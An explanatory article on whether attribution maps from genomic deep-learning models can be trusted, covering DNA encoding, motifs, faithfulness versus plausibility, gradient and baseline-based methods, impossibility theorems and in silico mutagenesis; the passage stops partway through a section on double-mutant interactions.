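# Testing whether explanations of genomic deep-learning models can be trusted

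## DNA models, motifs and what an explanation claims

Genomic deep-learning models are neural networks that predict, from a stretch of DNA, what a laboratory would measure: whether a particular protein binds it, whether it lies open or tightly packed, how active a nearby gene is, or where the cell splices the resulting RNA. They are mainly used on the non-coding genome, the DNA that does not encode proteins. More than 98% of the genetic variation observed in humans is non-coding (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*), and laboratories can test the effects of only a small fraction of it.

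The networks have millions to billions of parameters and give no reasons for their predictions. An explanation method is any procedure that tries to supply the reasons by identifying which parts of the input, or which features inside the network, produced the prediction. It usually produces an attribution map, which scores each base by how much it contributed to one prediction. Biologists use these maps to look for the sequences that control genes. Whether that is wise depends on how the networks take in DNA and what they learn to predict.

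### How DNA enters a network, and what comes out

Most models use one-hot coding. Each base becomes a column of four entries, with a 1 in the row for that base and a 0 in the other three, so the sequence GATA looks like this:

| | G | A | T | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| G | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

One-hot coding keeps every base in its own place and implies no order among the bases, as Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Learning for Deciphering the Plant Cis-Regulatory Code*. Writing A, C, G and T as 1, 2, 3 and 4 would be shorter but would impose a false order. One-hot coding is also convenient for explanation, because a score for a column is a score for a base. Some models read tokens instead. DNABERT-2, for instance, uses byte-pair encoding, which merges letters that often occur together into chunks of varying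 length. These chunks need not line up with biological boundaries, so a score per token can spread the importance of a short binding site over neighbouring bases.

The labels a network trains on are laboratory measurements. ChIP-seq uses an antibody to pull out a chosen protein together with the DNA it sits on. Sequencing that DNA produces reads that pile up over bound regions, and software marks the tall piles as peaks. ATAC-seq and DNase-seq measure accessibility using an enzyme (the Tn5 transposase and the DNase-I nuclease, respectively) that cuts DNA wherever it can reach it, so cuts accumulate in open regions. RNA-seq and CAGE measure expression by counting the RNA that genes produce.

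All of these assays measure the genome as it naturally occurs. In a massively parallel reporter assay (MPRA), the experimenter instead chooses thousands of short sequences, natural or invented, and measures how much activity each one drives. However, Kathail, Bajwa and Ioannidis (2024) note in *Leveraging genomic deep learning models for the prediction of non-coding variant effects* that MPRAs do not reflect activity within the native chromatin, the packaging of DNA and protein in which a sequence normally sits.

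Small convolutional networks are the oldest of the main model families. According to *Transformer models in genomics* (Farooq, Atito and colleagues, 2026), DeepBind and DeepSEA made them popular around 2015. These networks slide short pattern detectors along the sequence, combine the detectors' responses in later layers and typically return the probability that the sequence lies in a peak.

Profile models such as BPNet and ChromBPNet also use convolutions, but they predict the whole curve of reads. Pampari, Shcherbina and colleagues built ChromBPNet for accessibility data (*ChromBPNet*, 2025). It reads 2,114 bases and predicts two things for a 1,000-base segment: the total number of reads and how those reads are distributed base by base. Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* that training on quantitative profiles captures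 information that yes-or-no labels miss, such as motif strength, and substantially improves predictions for single-base variants.

Long-range models exist because the sequences that control a gene can lie far from it. Enformer takes about 200,000 bases as input and predicts in 128-base bins. AlphaGenome takes a million bases and predicts 5,930 human tracks, some at single-base resolution. A track is one kind of measurement in one kind of cell, laid out along the genome.

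Genomic language models are first trained without assay data. DNABERT-2 learns to fill in hidden portions of a sequence, and Evo 2 learns to predict the next base. *Foundation models in plant molecular biology* reports that Evo 2 has up to 40 billion parameters and was trained on more than 9.3 trillion bases. These models output a probability for each possible base or token at a given position. Unless such a model is then trained on assay data, an explanation of its output explains why a base is likely in a genome, not why a protein binds there.

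### Motifs, weight matrices and logos

People mostly hope to find motifs in an attribution map. Transcription factors (TFs) are proteins that bind DNA at short patterns and raise or lower gene activity. Humans have about 1,600 of them, according to *MetArea*, a paper on software for analysing pairs of binding sites, and a site is typically 6 to 20 bases long. A TF usually binds many similar sequences, and a motif summarises the whole set. Well under half of the positions stay even moderately constant from site to site.

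To write a motif down, biologists line up known binding sites and count how often each base occurs at each position. That table is the position frequency matrix. Comparing each frequency with chance turns it into a position weight matrix, or PWM:

$$w_i(b) = \log_2 \frac{p_i(b)}{0.25}$$

Here $p_i(b)$ is the frequency of base $b$ at position $i$, and 0.25 is the chance rate if all four bases are equally common. Suppose 85% of the sites have an A at a given position and each of the other bases appears in 5%. Then A has a weight of about 1.8 at that position and each of the others about −2.3. The score of a candidate site is the sum of the weights of its bases.

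Summing treats every position as independent of the rest. *JASPAR 2026* (Ovek Baydar, Rauluseviciute and colleagues, 2025), which describes the latest release of the standard open database of motifs, lists this as a well-known limitation, along with the lack of genomic context. In practice, according to Pampari and colleagues, finding a motif in a sequence, even an accessible one, is weak evidence that a protein is bound to it, because TFs occupy only a small fraction of their potential sites. Binding depends partly on motif grammar, the rules on which motifs must occur together, in what order and at what spacing. A deep network might learn these rules, which a single PWM cannot express, and this is a large part of why people want to explain such networks.

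A sequence logo is a picture of the frequency matrix. Each position has a stack of letters whose total height is 2 bits minus the entropy of the four base frequencies, so a position where all four bases are equally common has no height. Each letter's share of the stack equals its frequency. In the example above, the stack is about 1.15 bits tall and the A fills nearly 1 bit of it.

Researchers often draw attribution maps in the same style as motif logos, as rows of tall and short letters, so readers can easily confuse the two. Letter height in a motif logo reflects how often a base occurs across many bound sites, whereas in an attribution map it reflects how much a base in a particular sequence contributed to one of a model's outputs.

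### Three properties that come apart

If an attribution map gives a GATA motif high scores, a reader might conclude both that the network relied on the motif and that the cell does. These conclusions need different evidence. We write $f$ for the trained network, $x$ for the sequence and $E$ for the explanation.

Faithfulness is the degree to which $E$ reflects what $f$ uses to compute $f(x)$, whether or not that is biologically correct. Biological validity is the degree to which the highlighted sequence has the claimed effect in cells. Plausibility is the degree to which $E$ looks right to an expert, so it depends only on the reader.

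The distinction between faithfulness and plausibility comes from research on natural language processing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers kept conflating the two. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility more bluntly, counting an explanation as plausible if it is convincing, even when the model is wrong and the explanation is unfaithful.

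Jacovi and Goldberg's argument about testing carries over to genomics almost unchanged. They say people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who already understood the model would not need one. Comparing explanations with known right answers does not help either, because those answers show what the model should have done, and an explanation also has to account for the model's mistakes. So the very common check of whether a map highlights a known motif does not test what the network used, though a match makes the map more plausible and perhaps more likely to be biologically valid.

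They also propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation simpler than the model must lose information, so it will always fail on some input. It is more useful to find out for which models, tasks and inputs it is faithful enough.

An explanation can have some of these properties and lack others, as two invented cases show. In one, a network predicts with probability 0.91 that a sequence is open chromatin in developing red blood cells. The map puts its tallest letters on AGATAA, the textbook motif of GATA1, a TF those cells depend on. But scrambling that motif, alone or together with every other copy in the sequence, only lowers the prediction to 0.90. The network relied on something else, so the map is unfaithful. It is still highly plausible, and it may even be biologically valid, if destroying the site in real cells would close the chromatin. A program that looked up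 motifs in a database and coloured the hits would draw the same map for any network, including an untrained one. Jacovi and Goldberg suspect that plausible but unfaithful is the worst combination, because nothing about the explanation prompts anyone to doubt it.

In the other case, the training data pair bound sites from GC-rich promoters with unbound sequences from everywhere else, and the network has in effect learned to count Gs and Cs. It predicts 0.88 for one sequence. Shuffling the bases does not change the prediction, but replacing half of the Gs and Cs with As and Ts lowers it to 0.30. The map gives every G and C a similar small score and shows no motif, so an expert would probably dismiss it as noise. It is wrong as a claim about what makes the protein bind, but it describes the network accurately. It is also more useful than the cleaner-looking GATA1 map because it reveals a fault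 in the training data.

### Where an apparent explanation can go wrong

When a map looks wrong, or looks right for the wrong reason, the fault can lie in the explanation method, the trained model, the assay that produced the labels, or the database used to check the map.

Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, ran five methods on the same trained networks and compared the maps. No two methods had an average rank correlation above 0.373, where 1 would mean the same ordering of bases. That figure somewhat overstates the disagreement, because a correlation over all positions gives a lot of weight to the order of bases that hardly matter. When Zhou and colleagues compared only each method's top 20 bases, the closest pair had an overlap of 0.494 (shared bases divided by all bases that either method picked), or roughly 13 bases in common. Some methods estimate how sensitive the output is to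 small changes and others how much each base adds to the total, as Nagai and colleagues explain, so two different maps can each be right about their own quantity. The result can also depend strongly on how an analyst summarises the model's output, since a map explains a single number and a profile model returns a thousand or so. Still, most readers take a map to show what the model used, and on that reading the five cannot all be right.

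Even a perfect explanation method describes only what one particular network learned. *Refining sequence-to-activity models by increasing model resolution* applied one attribution method, DeepLIFT, to the same 1,082 sequences in two models of immune-cell chromatin, and 23 groups of motifs appeared significantly more often in the maps from the higher-resolution model. Some gap was to be expected, because the sequences were ones that this model predicted better. Pooling explanations over many models is a popular remedy, but *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025), which concerns lists of genes rather than DNA sequences, warns that there may be no single fitted model that contains most of the genes on a consensus list, in which case it is hard to say what the list explains.

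Training labels can contain patterns that come from the assay and have nothing to do with regulation. Tn5, the enzyme used in ATAC-seq, cuts some sequences more readily than others. When Pampari and colleagues trained a plain profile model on ATAC-seq data, the attribution maps for profile shape highlighted many bases that matched Tn5's preferences rather than those of any TF. This can happen even when the explanation method and the training are sound, because the network learns the enzyme's bias from the data.

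The motif databases used to check explanations can themselves be incomplete or wrong. JASPAR's core collection now holds 2,633 motif profiles, and in the latest release its curators removed 7, demoted 12 for lack of support in the literature and replaced the matrices of 13 more. Yu, Soh and colleagues (2025), in *Positional distribution of transcription factor binding sites in the human genome*, derived new matrices for 196 human TFs and revised those of 119. A highlighted pattern that is missing from the database may therefore be a mistake or a discovery, and checking the database cannot settle which. Even a match may identify only a structural family and not a specific protein, because TFs in the same family often have nearly the same motif.

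JASPAR has added a collection of motifs that its team obtained by training 1,259 BPNet models and explaining them with DeepLIFT and a motif-clustering program. Grading a new DeepLIFT map against that collection is therefore partly circular, though the team reduced this problem considerably by checking the motifs against independent test-tube evidence.

High accuracy on unseen sequences doesn't show that a model has learned the right things or that its explanations can be trusted. Test accuracy only compares predictions with labels, so it doesn't test the explanation method or the motif database. The held-out labels also come from the same assay as the training labels, so learning the assay's quirks raises the score. Pampari and colleagues' plain model predicted profile shapes almost as well as the noise in the data allows, partly by learning Tn5's sequence bias.

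Inferring how a trained model works from its accuracy requires assuming that two models make the same predictions if and only if they arrive at them in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the literature relies on this assumption. The GC counter shows how it fails. If every bound sequence in the test set has both the motif and a high GC content, and every unbound one has neither, a network that reads the motif and a network that counts Gs and Cs get identical scores. Zhou and colleagues call accuracy and explanation quality "orthogonal", which is slightly too strong, since a network that predicts at chance has learned nothing worth explaining. Accuracy is necessary, but it cannot distinguish the two networks in the GC example.

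## Scores from gradients and reference comparisons

Many attribution maps come from one of two calculations. A gradient measures local sensitivity, which is how fast the output would change if the input changed slightly. A reference comparison takes the difference between the predictions for the sequence and for a "feature-free" baseline input, and divides it among the sequence's bases. The two methods can disagree completely even on a network with one input, and readers often confuse them.

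| Method | Question it answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | How fast does the output change with each entry, at this sequence? | One backward pass |
| Gradient × input | What would that slope add up to, starting from all zeros? | One backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | What is each base's share of the gap, along a straight path from the baseline? | Usually 20 to 300 gradient passes |
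| DeepLIFT | What is its share, using finite differences at every unit? | One backward pass per baseline |
| DeepSHAP | What is its average share over many baselines? | One backward pass per baseline |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | What is its share of the output itself? | One backward pass |

### Slopes at the sequence itself

A saliency map is the gradient of the output with respect to the one-hot input,

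$$G_{l,b} = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_{l,b}}$$

for position $l$ and base $b$. Each position gets four scores, three of them for bases that are not there.

The best-known weakness of gradients is saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, although $x$ is the only reason the output is not 0. Similarly, when a network predicts binding with near certainty, the gradient over the motif responsible can be close to zero.

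Gradient × input multiplies each gradient by the corresponding input entry, which for DNA keeps the score of the base that is present and drops the other three. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, point out that this implicitly uses a baseline of all zeros. The product doesn't fix saturation, and it can jump when the input changes only slightly. For example, if a unit stays at zero until its input passes 10, the input's score is 0 just below that point and about 10 just above it, where the unit's bias term gets −10, though the output has barely changed. On simulated DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues found that scores rose abruptly once a motif match reached a certain strength and hardly distinguished stronger matches from each other. Weak chance matches could therefore get unduly high scores.

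### Shares of a difference

Integrated gradients average the slope over the whole route from the baseline $x'$ to the sequence $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the saturated example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the route and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full change in output. In practice, a program sums the gradient at a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5% of the integral, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking that the scores sum to $f(x)-f(x')$ and using more steps if they do not.

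DeepLIFT gets its scores without the repeated gradient passes. It runs both the sequence and the baseline through the network and records the difference in activation, $\Delta$, at every unit. In a linear layer, input $i$ contributes $w_i \Delta x_i$. At a nonlinearity such as a ReLU, the Rescale rule replaces the derivative with the ratio

$$m_{\Delta x \Delta y} = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x}$$

and the method chains these multipliers back to the input the way ordinary backpropagation chains derivatives. The score of an input is its multiplier times its own $\Delta$. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves that the Rescale rule amounts to integrated gradients applied one layer at a time.

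The Rescale rule can miss inputs that matter only in combination. A second rule, RevealCancel, addresses this by tracking positive and negative contributions separately and averaging the effect of each with and without the other. Shrikumar and colleagues compared the two rules on 200-base synthetic sequences, using a network that had to recognise when motifs for both GATA1 and another transcription factor, TAL1, were present. In sequences containing both motifs, the Rescale rule, integrated gradients and gradient × input occasionally gave a strong TAL1 match a total score of zero or less. Using RevealCancel on the fully connected layer corrected this. Using it on every layer added noise, so they preferred to keep Rescale on the convolutional layers. They chose this mixture after trying three versions on this one simulation, and it did worse than RevealCancel alone on handwritten digits, so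 it is hard to say which version would suit a new genomic model.

DeepSHAP connects DeepLIFT to Shapley values, a method of sharing out costs that comes from economics. To get a Shapley value, one switches the features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, notes how much the output moves at each switch, and averages over every possible order of switching. With $n$ features there are $n!$ orders, so nobody computes this exactly for a long sequence. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) proposed solving small components of the network exactly and combining the results with DeepLIFT's chain rule. For a set $D$ of baselines, the final score is

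$$\phi(f,x) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x' \in D} \phi(f,x,x')$$

*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows that attributions must be computed against each baseline separately and then averaged. Averaging the baselines first gives a different and incorrect answer when the model is nonlinear. Even with the correct order, the chain rule and the local shortcuts make both DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP biased estimators of Shapley values, according to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022). A map labelled "SHAP values" from a deep network may therefore show only biased approximations of them.

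Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) shares out the output itself. Starting from $f(x)$, it passes "relevance" $R$ back through each layer in proportion to what each unit contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj} + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\sum_k x_k w_{kj}\big)}\, R_j$$

The small $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Shrikumar and colleagues note that, apart from such numerical fixes, the original LRP rules give the same map as gradient × input up to a scaling factor. The rules therefore have the same problems as gradient × input. Later variants add separate rules for the attention layers of transformers.

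### The baseline decides what counts as a contribution

A black picture is an obvious baseline for an image, but DNA has no blank letter, so analysts use several substitutes. The simplest is all zeros, but a network trained on one-hot sequences was never given such an input during training. Phuycharoen, Zarrineh and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering tissue-specific binding features from differential deep learning*, observe that the network's prediction on it is not well defined. A second substitute puts the background frequency of each base at every position, for example 0.25 for all four. No real sequence looks like that either, though the entries at each position sum to one. The third is a set of shuffled copies of the sequence being explained, which are valid DNA strings. A dinucleotide shuffle preserves the counts of each letter and each adjacent pair, such as CG.

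The GC-counting network shows how much this choice matters. Suppose its output is simply the number of Gs and Cs, and the sequence has 100 bases, 80 of them G or C. Adding up the four entries at each position, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both give these scores:

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Score of each G or C | Score of each A or T | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0 | +1 | 0 | 80 |
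| 0.25 for every base | 50 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 30 |
| Many shuffled copies | 80 | about +0.2 | about −0.8 | 0 |

All three rows are correct. With shuffled copies as the reference, the score measures the effect of the letters' order beyond that of their composition, and for this network order has no effect. People searching for motifs usually want this comparison. It is unsuitable for checking whether a network relies on GC content, because shuffling leaves GC content unchanged.

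Shrikumar and colleagues advise analysts to ask what they want to measure differences against. Sundararajan and colleagues add that the baseline should contain no signal and should have a prediction near zero. A single shuffled copy may contain a motif by chance, which is one reason to average over several. Phuycharoen and colleagues also tried real DNA, averaging over ten mouse enhancer regions where the protein they studied had no detected binding. This advice doesn't settle on one right baseline, so a published map is hard to interpret unless the paper also reports the baseline used.

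### Reducing a profile to one number

A map explains a single number, so an analyst must first reduce a profile model's many outputs to one value. The obvious options are the total, the mean, the value at one chosen position, or a sum that gives more weight to positions where the model predicts more reads.

Suppose a profile has two positions, and the network predicts 10 reads at each without a certain site but 16 and 4 with it. If the analyst explains the total, the site's effect is 0. Explaining the first position alone gives +6, and the second alone gives −6. Weighting the two positions by their predicted shares of the reads, 0.8 and 0.2, gives $0.8 \times 6 - 0.2 \times 6 = 3.6$. These scores differ only because the analyst chose a different output to explain. So a base that looks irrelevant in a map of total accessibility may still strongly affect the profile's shape. Nagai and colleagues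 mention a method called PISA that makes a separate map for each output position, which avoids this choice but produces many more maps.

Classifiers have a smaller version of the same problem. Their last step usually converts a number called the logit into a probability between 0 and 1. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a logit equal to $x_1 + x_2$, with a baseline where both inputs are 0 and the probability is 0.5. When $x_1=50$ and $x_2=0$, the probability is almost exactly 1, and $x_1$ is credited with the whole increase of 0.5. When $x_1=x_2=100$, the probability is still about 1, so the two inputs split the same increase and $x_1$ is credited with only 0.25, although its contribution to the logit has doubled. For this reason, they explain the logit rather than the probability.

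### Gradients that point away from DNA

One source of noise comes from one-hot coding itself. A network will accept any four numbers at a position, but real DNA only ever supplies a 1 and three 0s, which sum to one. Take a trained network $f$, pick a position $l$ and any constant $c$, and define

$$\tilde f(x) = f(x) + c\,\big(x_{l,A} + x_{l,C} + x_{l,G} + x_{l,T} - 1\big)$$

The bracket is zero for every real sequence, so the two functions make identical predictions on all the training and test data, and no experiment on DNA could favour one over the other. But their gradients at position $l$ differ by $c$ for each of the four bases, so a saliency map includes a constant that the data do not determine.

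In geometric terms, the allowed combinations of four numbers lie on a flat surface, the simplex, and $c$ is the part of the gradient perpendicular to it. Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, remove that part by subtracting the mean of the four gradients at each position:

$$G^{\text{corrected}}_{l,b} = G_{l,b} - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{b'} G_{l,b'}$$

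Suppose the gradients for A, C, G and T are (0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Subtracting their mean, 0.6, gives corrected values of (0.3, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1). This doesn't change the differences between bases, which determine the estimated effect of a substitution, but it can change the plot a lot. If the sequence has a C here, gradient × input draws a C of height 0.5, as if it supported the prediction. But the same gradients imply that replacing the C with G or T would have no effect and that replacing it with A would raise the output by 0.4, so the corrected score of −0.1 has the right sign.

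Majdandzic and colleagues measured how far gradients tilt away from the simplex. The gradient in this example tilts by about 74°. In a deep network trained on synthetic sequences, the gradient tilted by more than 60° at roughly 5–15% of the positions in each map, and by more than 30° at 20–40%. Networks trained on ChIP-seq data gave similar figures. Larger random starting weights increased the tilt, which is expected if $c$ is partly left over from initialisation.

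For the main test, they generated 20,000 sequences of 200 bases. Positive sequences contained three to five motifs drawn from a pool for five TFs, and negative sequences contained motifs drawn from a larger background pool. They trained four network designs 50 times each from different starting weights and made maps with four gradient methods (saliency, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and expected gradients). They then scored every map against the true motif positions before and after the correction. All three similarity measures improved consistently after the correction.

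Of those measures, cosine similarity had to improve. It compared the full map with a target whose four entries at each position sum to zero, and removing the perpendicular part of a map can never lower a positive cosine with such a target. The other two measures test whether bases inside planted motifs score higher than bases outside them. They were not guaranteed to improve, so their results deserve more weight.

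Real ChIP-seq data have no known answer, so Majdandzic and colleagues compared each map with the average over 50 networks. The correction brought maps closer to this average, and the improvement was larger where the angle was larger. This is weaker evidence, because averaging over networks tends to cancel a random constant, so removing the constant from one map would bring it closer to the average whether or not the average is right. They also showed cleaner-looking logos for two published models, DeepSTARR and Basset, but they picked these examples partly because the correction had made the motifs look compelling.

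The correction takes one line of code and its algebra is sound, so there is little reason to leave it out. Majdandzic and colleagues rarely saw a map look worse afterwards, though they say the change is often subtle and does not remove other sources of noise. In their 2026 review, Nagai and colleagues still list it as a way to reduce the problem, but Koo co-wrote both papers, so the review is not an independent test. The correction subtracts a mean, which does not smooth a locally rough function. Nagai and colleagues warn that a function fitted for accuracy can be rough in this way, which makes gradients unstable even when predictions on held-out data are good.

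The correction also matters less for some baselines. If the baseline's entries sum to one at each position, the four differences $x - x'$ sum to zero, and the unwanted constant cancels when the analyst adds up the four scores. It does not cancel with a baseline of all zeros. With either baseline, the integrated gradients path passes through inputs such as "half A, half C", which never occur in training.

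### What the axioms leave open

With so many methods and no answer key, some researchers have tried to settle the matter by proof. Sundararajan and colleagues took this route because every empirical test they could think of mixed up three kinds of fault: artefacts of altering the input, a misbehaving model and a misbehaving explanation method. They stated properties that any good method should have. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference from the baseline:

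$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

Implementation invariance requires two networks with the same output for every input to get the same scores, however differently they are built inside.

DeepLIFT satisfies the first property and fails the second. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with two networks,

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

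which always agree. At the input (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), both output 1. Working through the Rescale rule gives scores of (1.5, −0.5) for $f$ and (2, −1) for $g$. Integrated gradients give (1.5, −0.5) for both.

LRP has the same defect, and newer versions have kept it. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies a recent rule for multiplication, which splits relevance equally between two factors, to $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$. The inputs 2, 3 and 4 score 6, 6 and 12 if the product is computed as $(2 \times 3) \times 4$, but 12, 6 and 6 if it is computed as $2 \times (3 \times 4)$. In either order, setting any one input to zero reduces the product from 24 to zero.

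Passing both tests, as integrated gradients do, does not show that a method is faithful. A method that divides $f(x)-f(x')$ equally among all the bases would also pass. It is complete because completeness constrains only the sum of the scores, and it is implementation invariant because it uses only two outputs of the model. But it gives every base in a sequence the same score, whatever the sequence.

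Implementation invariance is less useful in genomics than it appears, because it guarantees identical attributions only for networks that agree on every possible input, including inputs that are not DNA. Two networks could agree on all real sequences but differ on an input such as "half A, half C". Integrated gradients could then give them different maps without violating the axiom, even though their predictions for real DNA would be identical.

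Further axioms narrow the choice of method but do not determine it, and none specifies the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that integrated gradients are the only single-path method that treats interchangeable inputs alike. Shapley values, which average over several paths, also treat such inputs alike but can give different results. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3) with a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result seems "somewhat subjective". Shapley values have their own uniqueness proof, but *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that there are many ways to apply them to a model, with very different results. Some versions give credit to features the model never uses.

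### The impossibility theorems

The most serious challenge to the axiomatic approach is that completeness may itself do harm. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether someone who sees only the scores can work out how the model behaves near the input, for instance whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output. They treat this as a hypothesis test between two behaviours. Their main theorem applies to any method that is complete and linear, where linear means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP both qualify. For every such method and every way of reading its scores,

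$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

in the worst case over models. A coin flip does equally well.

Three models with one feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 2 show why. The first is the saturated model from earlier, which rises to 1 and stays flat. The second is $x/2$. The third rises to 2 at $x=1$ and then falls to 1 at $x=2$. All three go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so completeness forces a score of 1 for each. Yet a slight increase in $x$ from 2 doesn't change the first output, raises the second and lowers the third. The score depends only on the outputs at the baseline and the input, so the reader can't learn from it how the model responds to small changes near the input.

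The theorem has two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary over an interval around $x$, and some of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood in question. Second, the class of models must include functions that behave as specified near $x$ and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Ordinary ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition, but linear models do not, and most methods explain linear models correctly.

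Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, since the worst case may not be typical. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, moved features by up to 10% of their range, and checked whether the scores predicted the response. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing almost everywhere. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was near chance. Similarly, the theory shows that for a small enough change, the plain gradient can always distinguish a sensitive feature from an insensitive one. The older, cruder method is therefore better at answering the question it was designed for. A high share from integrated gradients is poor evidence about what a small change would do, even if it is correct as a share of a difference.

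Replies have extended the result more than they have disputed it. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the problem is worse, because scores for individual features fail even on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features together, which for DNA might mean scoring whole motifs. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a separate theorem that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear (they rise and fall together). Averaging scores over many models restores stability but loses completeness within each correlated group.

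The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not directly cover real DNA, so it is unclear how far it applies to genomics. They assume continuous inputs and say the proof would extend to discrete inputs with "more than a few" distinct values, but a one-hot entry has only two possible values. Their experiments also included no networks that take DNA sequence as input. The underlying worry still applies, since a complete score depends on the baseline and a biologist usually wants to know what a mutation would do.

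They propose defining the question exactly and then querying the model many times. With continuous features, it takes about 20,000 evaluations to detect, with over 90% sensitivity, whether a reasonably smooth model responds to ten features. DNA is much easier to test, because a sequence of 1,000 bases has only 3,000 single-base substitutions and a computer can run them all.

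## Scores from mutating the sequence

An analyst can edit the DNA and run the network again instead of using gradients. The score is the difference between the two predictions, so the method works even when the model's weights are private. Every input is a real DNA string, which avoids stray gradient components and inputs that are half A and half C.

### One base at a time

In silico mutagenesis (ISM) applies every possible single-base change to a sequence. The program records the prediction for the original sequence $x$, changes the first base to each of the other three letters in turn, and runs the network on each mutant. It then restores the first base and does the same at every other position. Each score is

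$$\mathrm{ISM}_{l,b} = f(x^{\,l \to b}) - f(x)$$

where $x^{\,l \to b}$ is the sequence with base $b$ written at position $l$. The scores fill a table of four rows and as many columns as there are bases, with a zero wherever $b$ is the letter already there. A 200-base sequence needs 600 mutants, and the 2,114 bases that ChromBPNet reads need 6,342, against one backward pass for a saliency map.

In *Global importance analysis*, Koo, Majdandzic and colleagues (2021) call ISM the gold standard for interpreting genomic networks. It is hard to fault as a measure of single mutations, because the score for changing a C to a T at position 50 is the resulting change in the model's prediction. Errors arise when people summarise the scores. A logo needs one height per position, and Koo and colleagues use the square root of the sum of squares of the three substitution effects. The letter is therefore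 0.69 tall whether all three substitutions lower the prediction by 0.4 or all three raise it by 0.4, so the logo doesn't show whether the original base raises or lowers the prediction.

ISM scores also vary from one trained network to another. *Deep mendelian randomization* describes running ISM on an ensemble of networks, which gives an average effect and an uncertainty for each mutation.

### Two sites, four networks

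The more serious limitation is that ISM makes only one change at a time. Suppose a sequence can contain two binding sites, with $s_1$ and $s_2$ equal to 1 when the corresponding site is present and 0 when it is absent. An OR network outputs $\min(1, s_1+s_2)$, which is 1 if either site is present. An AND network outputs $s_1 s_2$, which is 1 only if both are present. A third network outputs $(s_1+s_2)/2$, and a fourth always outputs 1.

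Nagai and colleagues explain that removing a feature tests whether it is necessary for the prediction, and inserting it into randomised sequences tests whether it is sufficient. In this example, removal starts with both sites present and insertion starts with neither. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the scores of $s_1$ and $s_2$.

| Network | Gradient × input | Remove one site | Integrated gradients | Insert one site | Drop when both are removed |
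|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| AND | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | 1 |
| Additive | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| Ignores both | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

In the OR network, either site alone is enough to produce the full output, so removing one changes nothing. Single-site removal therefore gives the same zeros as it does for the network that uses neither site. Gradient × input also gives zeros because the output has saturated.

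Integrated gradients do find the redundant sites. Along the path from "both absent" to "both present", the OR network's slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, while the AND network's slope climbs steadily from 0 to 1. Both slopes average 0.5. The additive network gets the same scores, so a reader can tell that the sites share the credit but not how they combine.

The double mutant resolves this when combined with the single ones. The interaction between the sites is

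$$I = f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

which is −1 for OR, +1 for AND and 0 for the other two. Those two are easy to separate, since removing both sites lowers the additive network's output by 1 and leaves the other unchanged.

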